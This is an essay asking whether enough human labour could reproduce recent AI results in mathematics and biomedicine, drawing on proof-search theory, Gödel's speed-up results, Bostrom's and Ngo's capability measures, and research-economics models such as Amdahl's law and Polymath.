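# Could enough human effort reproduce AI's results in mathematics and biomedicine, and what would show that it could not?

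## What does it mean to say that enough people could have done it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results in mathematics and biomedicine that researchers had not reached on their own. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points in the plane. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents, all running on its model Claude, had made a discovery in molecular biology.

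People often respond to such news by saying a large enough team would have got there too. The newsletter essay *Brute intelligence* describes "a million scientists working in a million labs", all trying the same thing. On this view, AI adds only to the *scale of labour*, by providing more attempts, hours and workers, with less fatigue, for tasks people can already do. The rival view is that some results already show a *new capability*, which here means success at a task where people would have almost no chance of succeeding, even with as much extra labour as any realistic budget allowed. A *qualitative break* is the point at which AI results show a new capability.

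### The argument and its missing premise

The case for the scale-of-labour view comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system works with methods that people already know.
2. Each step it takes is a step that a person could take.
3. So its work differs from human work only in quantity, and enough people with enough time would have produced the same result.

There is fairly good evidence that the methods are known ones. The astrophysicist Adam Frank points out, in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The unit distance disproof fits his description. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the disproof's crucial ideas to earlier papers in number theory. In it, nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the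 proof and add individual comments, some of them relevant to whether a person could take each step. Arul Shankar considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Victor Wang notes that the shortened version is only a few pages long for a reader with a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory.

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and a co-author, is the most explicit published statement of the whole argument. They sort AI's mathematical results into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. The others apply known techniques to problems where the human experts either did not know the technique or did not think of using it. They write that an expert with the right background who set out to refute the unit distance conjecture "would probably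 have succeeded". Writing before the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, they also observe that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory. The economist Noah Smith makes a similar argument about science as a whole in *A golden age of science is coming* (Noahpinion). He argues that the supply of trained human brains used to limit research, and that AI removes this limit because anyone with enough computer chips can run more agents.

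This conclusion does not follow. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can make every move in a grandmaster's game, but most people could not win it, because choosing the moves is the hard part. The same is true of the steps in a proof. The argument therefore needs another premise, that choosing the right steps is also a matter of labour, so that enough tries will make up for a missing idea.

In Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner and another of the nine, suggests a way to quantify that premise. He would measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Suppose the shortest sufficient sequence of hints is k bits long (one bit settles one yes-or-no question) and the expert then needs time t to finish. An expert without the hints could still try all 2^k possible sequences of k bits, so Gowers proposes something like 2^k + t as the measure.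 He grants that it needs adjusting, for instance because some short hints are very surprising.

The formula shows that replacing even a little insight takes a great deal of labour. Suppose one try takes an expert one hour, and a *person-year*, one person working for one year, is 2,000 hours. Trying every possible ten-bit hint then takes about half a person-year. Trying every thirty-bit hint takes about 540,000 person-years, and every forty-bit hint about 550 million. The missing premise is therefore true for any finite hint if labour is unlimited, but false in practice even for quite short hints.

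### Three readings of "could have"

The claim that enough people could have done it can mean three different things. On the *unlimited reading*, people could reproduce the result if there were no limit on time or the number of workers. On the *budget reading*, a stated number of people could reproduce it within a stated time. On the *historical reading*, researchers without AI would have reached the result before long.

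The historical reading is the most demanding. If researchers would have found a proof by 2030, then the people in the field can find it within a budget of four years' work, and anything people can do within a budget they can also do without one. But people who could find a proof with unlimited effort might not be able to find it within a given budget, and even if they could, they would not necessarily have done so.

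In the case of the unit distance conjecture, whether enough people could have done it depends on the reading. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and believed that the number grows barely faster than n. The AI model found arrangements with decidedly more pairs. The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood, writing in Alon and colleagues, believes that if somebody had assembled the same kind of expertise a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and those people had spent about as much time searching as they later spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution, they would have found one. The result therefore passes on the budget reading, even with a small budget. But she rejects the historical reading, because without the AI's proof nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or gather that group, and the experts had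 no particular reason to agree to take part.

Thomas Bloom describes several unlikely events that had to coincide for a human to make the discovery. A good mathematician had to spend significant time on the problem and seriously try to disprove a statement that Erdős had repeatedly called true. The same person had to think it worthwhile to carry Erdős's original construction over to other number systems, and had to know enough class field theory, a specialised part of number theory, to see that existing results would complete the argument.

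Wood's estimate calls for some caution, because her imagined team sets out to find a counterexample and contains the right number theorists, and both choices come from knowing the answer. "Look for a counterexample" is the first hint on Gowers's own list, and he values it at more than one bit because most experts believed the conjecture. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and that the AI did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Wood and Alon can both be right, because Wood is describing an effort that nobody made, while Alon is describing the effort that people did make. More of that effort went into proving the conjecture than into refuting it, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also reported.

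Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives figures for estimating the human effort required. A group of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the group, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while he and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two. If "a few months" means three, the 59 successes would have taken about 15 person-years, which is little for a research community. But the community might never have done the work. Terence Tao, who also took part, called this kind of search through long lists of problems "tedious and thankless and not something humans want to do".

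### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about minds far more capable than human ones, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes the first kind as able to do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system across many very general fields. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, following Bostrom, defines the third kind as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains that a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and compares the gap to the one between people and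 other animals.

Greater speed and greater numbers both amount to more labour, and only superior quality would be a new capability. Small examples of the first two already exist. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Abhishek Saha spent one day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken him weeks. Anthropic's collective of 950 agents is an example of greater numbers.

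However, quality and speed are harder to separate than the names suggest. Bostrom notes that people can carry out the steps of any computation by hand, very slowly. The reading-group discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* considers whether a quality superintelligence is then anything other than a very fast human. On the unlimited reading, it is hard to see what else it could be. But the definition depends on the words "in practice", which put it on the budget reading.

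In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) classifies AI systems by how much human effort they can outperform. On most cognitive tasks, a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) beats most human experts who are given time t for the task. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as making new scientific discoveries. For superhuman systems, Ngo also counts the number of people. A "(t,n)-AGI" beats any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. When he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind "(1 year, 8 billion)-AGIs", which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

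Ngo's measure rates a system across many tasks, but its two numbers, the number of people (n) and the time they work (t), also apply to a single result. Anyone who claims that people could have produced a given theorem or drug candidate with limited effort should be able to state both. Wood nearly does this. Her n is about nine, and her t is the time those nine people spent on the AI's solution. The comparison should also count the AI's effort and its failures. Ngo deliberately leaves out how many copies of a system run and for how long, and Wood warns that a published success does not show all the times when AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

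n and t should be stated separately, not just as their product. A hundred people working for one year and ten people working for ten years both supply 100 person-years, but they may not achieve the same things, because some work contains *serial steps*, which cannot begin until an earlier step is finished. Extra workers do not speed these up. Ngo is optimistic and holds that even projects as long as the proof of Fermat's last theorem can almost always be split into subtasks that do not require the full context.

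A commenter under his post describes an experience that counts against this. While designing a new type of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, the commenter spent a month or two developing a set of connected concepts specific to that device, and could then respond immediately to new proposals. The comment was about the limits of language models, but it also applies to teams. Nine people who each spend a week on a problem may not reach the understanding that one person builds in two months.

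### Checking a theorem and checking a biomedical claim

Comparing machines with people also requires a rule for when a result counts as achieved, and mathematics has an unusually strict one. A proof derives a statement from accepted assumptions, called axioms, by rules of logic. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) explain that mathematicians can agree on which arguments are valid because anyone may insist on more detail, in principle until each step applies a single rule. They add that published proofs fall short of that ideal and often contain mistakes.

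A *formal proof* meets the ideal. It is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Most recent formal proofs use *Lean*, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Klowden and Tao estimate that converting an ordinary proof into a formal one by hand takes five to ten times as long as writing the original did.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one people meant. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians assume here that the natural numbers start at 1. If the file lets them start at 0, then 0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3 is a solution, and an AI system can produce a valid formal proof that the theorem is false. Somebody therefore has to read the stated theorem and its definitions, and check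 that no step is unfinished and no extra assumption has been added, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained when that proof appeared.

A person can usually read a theorem even when they can't read its proof. A *surveyable proof* is one that a person can read through and grasp as a whole. The Riemann proof is not surveyable, because it is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

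Formal proofs also show how weak the premise that a person could do each individual step is. Each step in a formal proof, however long or strange the proof, applies a rule that a patient person could apply. This would be as true of a proof from a quality superintelligence as it is of a student's homework, so the premise cannot help distinguish a new capability from a larger scale of labour. Evidence for that distinction has to come from the search that found the steps.

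Biomedicine has no counterpart to Lean. Whether a molecule blocks an enzyme, or a drug helps patients, depends on how cells and bodies behave, which people have to learn by experiment because they can't derive it from axioms. The experiment should include a comparison group where one is needed, and other laboratories should be able to repeat it. Even a good experiment leaves some doubt, since the sample may have been too small or the effect may not carry over from mice to people.

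This changes what people would have to reproduce. An AI system can finish a theorem by itself, but in biomedicine it often supplies a prediction, a molecule or a hypothesis, and a laboratory does the rest. (Protein structure prediction is closest to mathematics, because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the predicted one.) "People could have done it" may refer to the idea alone or to all the work up to the experiment, and the two need very different resources. According to MIT Technology Review, some critics of Anthropic's September announcement go further, arguing that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, which fits badly with presenting an AI system as the discoverer.

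Experiments also set a minimum for t. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many staff or agents work on it. Extra people or agents can only prepare other trials in the meantime.

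## Is any result out of reach for people with unlimited time?

With no limit on time or workers, people could prove nearly any theorem that AI has proved, whatever their mathematical ability. Klowden and Tao argue that AI tools can take research beyond "the limits of our own collective capacity". For research that ends in a proof, this can be true only if "capacity" means what people can do with limited time or workers.

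### Listing every possible proof

A formal proof is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. People could therefore write out every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, checking whether each one proves a given statement. If the statement has a proof, they would find it in a finite time.

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine that does this by working through the proofs in numerical order. (The German word means "decision problem".) Each proof comes from a series of choices between 0 and 1, so a whole number can encode it. The number of candidates doubles with each additional choice, as it does with each additional bit of hint in Gowers's measure of difficulty.

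The search is hopeless in practice even for short proofs. Suppose a proof has 1,000 symbols, about the length of a long paragraph, from an alphabet of 50. There are 50^1000 candidates, or about 10^1699. If eight billion people had each checked one candidate a second for the age of the universe, they would have checked about 3.5 × 10^27, enough to cover every string of up to 16 symbols. Skipping ungrammatical strings would help, but the number left would still grow exponentially with length.

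With unlimited time, people could search through every possible formal proof and eventually find one for any statement that has a proof. If a statement has no proof, the search would never end, and Turing showed that no general method can tell in advance whether a proof exists. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms. But when an AI system delivers a formal proof, it shows that its statement has one, so people with unlimited time could find it too. They could also find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, and every proof that a vastly superior mind could write in the same formal language. We therefore learn little about a proof from knowing that people could find it with unlimited time.

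In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, reproduced in Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021), Gödel asked how much faster than this a search could be. A machine can decide, for any formula and any number n, whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Gödel wanted to know how quickly the number of steps this takes must grow as n grows. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. He thought such slow growth entirely possible.

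He also said that where trial and error takes N steps, such a method would take about log N or (log N)² steps. In the example above, (log N)² is about 32 million, using base-2 logarithms. One person doing a step a second would finish in four or five working years, if we ignore the constant multiplier, which could be very large.

Buss points out that a method this fast would mean P = NP, roughly that whenever people can check a solution quickly, they can also find one quickly. He argues against such a method from two premises. The first is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. The second is that some of this difficulty takes the form of Gödel's question for values of n that are not excessively large. He concludes that nobody can answer the question reliably in a feasible time. The first premise already assumes much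 of this conclusion, so someone who shared Gödel's optimism would probably reject it. But their disagreement is entirely about how long the search must take, which matters only on the budget reading.

### Running a model by hand

People with unlimited time would not have to search blindly. They could copy what the AI system did, one calculation at a time.

The reason they could do so is in the same paper by Turing, which analyses how a person calculates. He imagines someone writing symbols in the squares of a long strip of paper. This person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see a limited number of squares at a glance, and have finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing notes, for example, that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The symbols in view and the person's state of mind determine the next step, which changes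 at most one symbol or moves the person's attention a short distance along the strip. Turing then describes a machine that does the same work.

He also gives a version that doesn't rely on states of mind. Suppose the person does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything. They can still finish the calculation if they leave a note each time explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. A different person could follow each note, so any number of people could take turns on a calculation too long for one lifetime.

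Turing argued that a machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following definite rules. The converse also holds, because his machines only read a symbol, write or erase one, and move along the strip, and a person with pencil and paper can do all of that. A language model is a program that such a machine could run, so people could work through it by hand, rolling dice where the model chooses its next word partly at random.

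Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI, uses 49 billion active parameters (stored numbers) to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 10^11 operations. If people did these operations by hand at ten seconds each, one token would take about 31,000 person-years of nonstop work, or about 136,000 at 2,000 hours a year. If eight billion people could share the work perfectly and never slept, they would need about two minutes per token.

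But the workers have to produce the tokens in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. A run of 100 million tokens would take them nearly 400 years. Sharing the work perfectly is also unrealistic, since many calculations within a single token have to wait for earlier ones, and the workers would have to pass one another enormous quantities of numbers.

Four centuries of work by everyone alive is still far less than the blind search would need, because the workers in this example are given the model's parameters. If they also had to train the model by hand on ten trillion tokens, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the same eight billion people would need more than 100 million years.

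Would these workers have discovered anything? In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a similar arrangement, now known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese. Searle argued that the person doesn't understand a word, and so that running a program is not enough for understanding.

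According to the systems reply, the best-known objection, the person doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rulebook and the notes. A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* similarly places the understanding in "the combined human-pencil system" when explaining how people think with the help of paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do everything in their head, and would still understand no Chinese.

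Workers running a model by hand need not understand the proof it produces, whether Searle or the systems reply is right. If Searle is right, nothing in the arrangement understands the proof, and if the systems reply is right, only the system as a whole has to. The workers would follow the same routine whether the output was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or any other text. They would have reproduced the proof without discovering it themselves, although some of them might come to understand it by reading it afterwards.

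### Whether people can understand everything

That last possibility raises a different question about whether people could understand any result, given enough time. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks they could. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

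Deutsch answers that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. He calls the claim that we lack something no machine could supply "just another claim that the world is not explicable", and considers it no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

In Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch applies the argument to AI. He says that brains can run any program, within the limits of their speed and memory, and that we could extend both with the same technology that gives another thinker more of them. If mathematical insight depended on a particular piece of brain tissue, an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it. Deutsch told Naval, another podcast host, that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have faster computers with more memory, but that those computers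 couldn't calculate anything ours can't.

Deutsch's claim depends on what he means by "can". Patel asked him whether Americans in the lowest group of a national literacy survey, who have trouble finding the expiry date on a driving licence, could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that those without brain damage could, provided they wanted to learn and absorbed a good deal of the surrounding culture. He also accepts that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. His remedy for a slow brain is to add a computer to it, which doesn't show what people could do without AI.

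Several commenters in the online discussion object that being able to compute something is not the same as understanding it. One says that in kindergarten they could already have learned every operation needed to work through semiconductor physics, but would have had no idea why they were doing any of it. Another points out that people can't wipe their brains and reload them, so some inborn way of thinking may limit every theory they form. A defender of Deutsch replies that Deutsch treats universal computation and universal explanation as separate claims. That is a fair reading of Deutsch, but it means the second claim needs its own argument, which Turing's analysis of calculation doesn't supply.

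The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, argues that there are things people cannot understand. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey may understand things that a rat can't, and people understand things, such as electrons, that a monkey can't. McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be free of such limits. He cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separates *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. Chomsky suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be one of these mysteries.

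McGinn's example is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it. But looking inward shows us our experiences, not how they depend on the brain, and examining the brain shows us only more physical structure. He concludes that people will never identify the property, though he admits that our long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

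If people were closed to a theory in McGinn's sense, meaning that human minds could not form the concepts it requires, adding workers would not help, because the new workers would have the same limit. A million monkeys are no closer to the concept of an electron than one monkey is. This is the clearest account philosophers have offered of something that no amount of human labour could replace.

Philosophers dispute whether McGinn has found a real case. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), which the philosopher Boudry co-wrote, denies that McGinn has shown that a true theory of consciousness is out of reach in principle. It distinguishes what people can grasp psychologically from what theories they can have at all. Physicists, for example, write down the equations of quantum mechanics and use them successfully, though many find it impossible to picture what the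 equations describe. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against another critic, the philosopher Kriegel.

No experiment is likely to settle this question soon. Deutsch calls his position a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute, and one commenter notes that people could not check for an idea no human could think of, because they would have to think of it. McGinn's position is hard to confirm, since a problem that no one has solved so far may only be very hard.

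In mathematics, though, cognitive closure would not prevent people from reproducing a result, because they can list strings of symbols without understanding them. If an AI system proved a theorem using a concept that nobody could make sense of, people could still trace the concept's formal definition back to simpler ones and check every line of the proof. They would then have the theorem without understanding it. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to meet milder cases of this more and more often, as proofs come without the reasoning that people use to discover and understand them. They call a formally correct proof that gives little insight "odorless".

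### How a new axiom can replace labour

A new way of thinking can also shorten a proof, and Gödel stated a theorem about how much. The theorem compares systems of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic allows general statements about whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic also allows them about sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on. Each system can prove everything the one below it can, and more.

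Gödel's speed-up theorem, which he announced in 1936, shows that no function a computer could calculate limits how much longer proofs can be in one system than in the next stronger one. For any such function f, however fast it grows, there is a statement that the stronger system can prove in n steps, while its shortest proof in the weaker system has more than f(n) steps.

Gödel never published a proof. Other logicians later proved versions of the theorem that measured length in symbols or applied to restricted languages. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps.

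A related result concerns the number of symbols in a proof. If a standard system of arithmetic, T, is consistent, then it can prove the true statement "T has no proof of a contradiction that is at most n symbols long". But Buss's talk describes work by the logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showing that T has no short proof of this statement. With a suitable choice of formal rules, the proof must have at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols.

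Now let n be 10^100. The statement fits on one line, but its proof in T needs roughly 10^95 symbols, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The next stronger system can prove that T never leads to a contradiction of any length, and the statement follows immediately.

With unlimited time, people who accepted only T's axioms would still find the long proof, since it is on the list. With any realistic amount of time and resources, they could not even write it down. If they accepted the stronger axioms, they could read a short proof instead, and this one new idea would save more labour than the physical world could provide.

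An AI system that worked from stronger axioms than mathematicians do could have the same advantage over them. But people can adopt new axioms too, and ordinary mathematics already uses set theory, which is far stronger than the systems in Gödel's theorem. People could list every possible axiom, but they could not learn from the list which ones to believe. Gödel made an exception for the choice of axioms in his letter, and this choice is the main reason to say that the unlimited reading is nearly always, rather than always, true of theorems.

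A proof's length doesn't measure the ability needed to produce it. In *Long and short proofs*, Calude and Staiger (2022) compared the length of a theorem with the length of its shortest proof, and concluded that a long proof doesn't guarantee that the theorem is important or even non-trivial. For example, nobody would need talent to produce the 10^95-symbol proof of the statement about T. A theorem with a long proof may also have a much shorter one that nobody has found yet.

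### Results that depend on experiments

The enumeration argument works because people can recognize a proof by reading it. They could also list every biomedical hypothesis of the form "this molecule blocks this enzyme", along with its denial, and the list would include every true one. But they could not tell which were true by reading them, so they would learn nothing about enzymes from the list.

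Deutsch gave Naval an example from physics. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity contains a constant, now called G, whose value Newton didn't know. Deutsch regards the theory as complete without it, because the explanation is the same whatever the value is. A list of every three-digit number would include the first three digits of G but wouldn't show which entry was correct, so Henry Cavendish had to design and build a delicate apparatus to find the value. Deutsch adds that almost all the effort in an experiment goes into working out what errors could occur and then preventing or measuring them.

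People with unlimited time might be able to calculate the outcome of an experiment instead of carrying it out. Patel's interview discusses a principle, associated with Deutsch, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. If that principle is correct, people could work out by hand whether a molecule blocks an enzyme. They would need the correct physical laws and the atoms' starting positions, both of which people learn from experiments. That may be possible in principle for one molecule and one enzyme. Predicting whether a drug will help patients would require similarly detailed knowledge of the condition of each patient's body.

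Running a biomedical AI model by hand wouldn't remove the need for experiments either. The workers could reproduce its predictions exactly, but its parameters would normally come from other people's laboratory measurements, and someone would still have to test each new prediction.

For results that depend on experiments, unlimited time has to include unlimited laboratory work as well as unlimited thought. That is a much larger assumption, because experiments use up materials, animals and volunteers, and there are far more possible proteins than any laboratory could ever make. Some opportunities to gather evidence also disappear. If an epidemic ends before anyone collects samples from patients, researchers may never be able to test a hypothesis about it, however long they work.

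## When can more people or more attempts make up for less ability?

Real research has a limited number of people and years, so on the budget reading the answer depends on how much labour a result would take. More labour can make up for less ability when people can try many different approaches at once and recognise progress. It helps much less when everyone tries the same thing, or when each step has to wait for the one before.

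### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose every attempt at a problem has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt is independent and has a small chance p of success, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. That is about 3,000 attempts if p is 1 in 1,000, and three billion if p is 1 in a billion.

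If each attempt at a problem takes an expert a month, a problem that needs 3,000 attempts takes 250 person-years, which 100 people could complete in two and a half years. A problem that needs three billion attempts takes 250 million person-years, so even 100,000 mathematicians who did nothing else would need 2,500 years. An AI system that solved the first problem would have saved people labour, while one that solved the second would have shown a new capability.

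Nobody knows p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for an unsolved problem. Past failures only put an upper limit on it. If 1,000 independent attempts have failed, p is probably below about 3 in 1,000, but it could be far lower.

One reason p can be tiny is that a solution may need many correct steps in a row. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, calls this the "Multiplicative Barrier", because the chance of success falls exponentially as the chain of reasoning gets longer. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a person gets each one right half the time. Their chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million, so they need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of success. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 12% of attempts and needs only 24. This moderate difference in skill at each step reduces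 the number of attempts needed by a factor of more than 100,000.

But if people can tell whether each step is right before they take the next one, the weaker person needs only two tries per step on average, or about 40 in all. Extra labour is therefore far more useful on problems where people can recognise partial progress. Lean gives only some of this help, because it checks whether a step is valid but not whether it leads towards the theorem.

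### Why researchers' attempts overlap

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but researchers' attempts are not. People in a field learn from the same textbooks and supervisors, use the same fashionable methods, and hear from the same experts which conjectures are probably true.

A field might have only a 1% chance of having the right general approach. If the approach is right, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and if it is wrong, every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 1,000, but 3,000 attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, instead of the 95% they would give if they were independent, and a million attempts would do no better. The unit distance conjecture was a real example, since most experts believed it. A few people assigned to assume it was false would have been more useful than many who shared the common view.

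Researchers also learn from one another's failed approaches and reuse partial results, so a later attempt may have a better chance than an earlier one. The formula leaves this out because it treats every attempt as a fresh start. But learning from earlier attempts requires waiting for them, which limits how many people can usefully work at once.

Economists have tried to measure how much research effort overlaps. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of economic growth in which the output of new ideas rises with the number of researchers raised to a power, usually written λ (lambda). Doubling the number of researchers doubles the output if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of the additional work duplicates what others are doing. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

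| λ | Output with 10 times as many researchers | Output with 1,000 times as many | Increase in researchers needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 178 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 1,024 times |

Estimates of the exponent vary widely. Samuel Kortum noted in 1993 that studies of how patents respond to research spending had found values between 0.1 and 0.6. Economists who model growth often assume a higher value, such as 0.75, or use 1 for simplicity. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, and a firm's returns can fall for reasons other than duplication, such as running out of easy projects.

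The exponent describes the average output of many projects, so it doesn't give the chance of solving one particular problem. As a rough illustration, if a λ of 0.75 did apply to a single problem, 3,000 attempts would be equivalent to only about 405 independent ones. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of success would drop from 95% to 33%.

### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much faster a calculation can run on many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to people. Let f be the fraction of a job that workers can share out, and N the number of workers. If one worker needs one unit of time for the whole job, N workers need 1 − f for the part that has to happen in order and f/N for the rest. They finish faster than one worker by a factor of:

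S = 1/((1 − f) + f/N)

If workers can share 90% of a job, ten of them finish about five times as fast as one, and 100 about nine times as fast. No team can finish more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes the same time however many people there are. A job that would take one person 50 years would take any team at least five.

Repeated attempts run into a similar limit. Three thousand people can work on a problem at the same time, but if each first needs five years of study, none will finish in four. A system that works 100 times as fast as a person also gets through steps that must be done in order 100 times as fast. Adding more people cannot match that speed, even if they supply enough person-years in total.

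The computer scientist John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's argument in 1988, observing that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the serial part is often a smaller share of the work. Similarly, a larger research community can work on more problems at once even if it cannot finish any one of them sooner.

Amdahl's law also assumes that workers don't get in one another's way. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted this was a great oversimplification. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and there are more people to keep informed. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 contains 4,950. Three thousand mathematicians who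 never spoke to one another would avoid these delays, but they couldn't build on one another's progress.

### Knowledge that has to meet in one mind

Talking does not always bring the right knowledge together. If one mathematician has a problem and another knows the technique that would solve it, neither will know to ask the other unless one of them suspects a connection. Someone who knows both may notice the connection at once. Bloom pointed out that a person would have needed this kind of combined knowledge to find the unit distance disproof.

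Suppose a solution needs two techniques out of 1,000, and each technique has its own specialist. There are 499,500 possible pairs of specialists, and an hour's meeting for each pair would take about 500 person-years in total, which is a lot but not impossible. If the solution needs three techniques, there are about 166 million possible groups, and an hour's meeting for each would take about 250,000 person-years. An hour may also be far too short for specialists to learn enough about one another's work to see the connection.

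People can learn a second field, but this takes years, and adding more people does not shorten it. The economist Benjamin Jones reported in 2009 that inventors in the United States were becoming older when they first obtained a patent, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. He attributed this to the growing amount each new inventor has to learn. A language model trained on much of the published literature has some knowledge of nearly every field, so a single run can try combinations of ideas that would otherwise require specialists to meet. People can do the same easily only if they already know which specialists to bring together.

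### What large groups of mathematicians have achieved

In January 2009 Gowers asked on his blog whether a large, open group could do mathematical research together. The projects that followed are known as Polymath, and the first was a search for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem says that in a version of noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares, however small, must complete a line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved it in 1991 using advanced methods from another area of mathematics.

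Gowers and the writer Michael Nielsen reported in *Nature* later in 2009 that 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments over 37 days, and by the end had the core of a new proof. Even if all 27 had worked full time, the total would have been less than three person-years. In 2011, Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur found that a small share of the participants had written most of the content, although nearly everyone had contributed something influential. Gowers and Tao, another Fields Medal winner, were among the most active. The project therefore shows how well a small group of strong mathematicians can work together, but gives little evidence about what thousands of less able people could do.

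Adam Marblestone writes in Asterisk that Polymath was limited by its dependence on people to manage and check contributions. He expects proof assistants such as Lean to remove this limit, because contributors would no longer have to trust one another or fully understand one another's work. Checking would then take much less effort, but people would still have to decide what to try.

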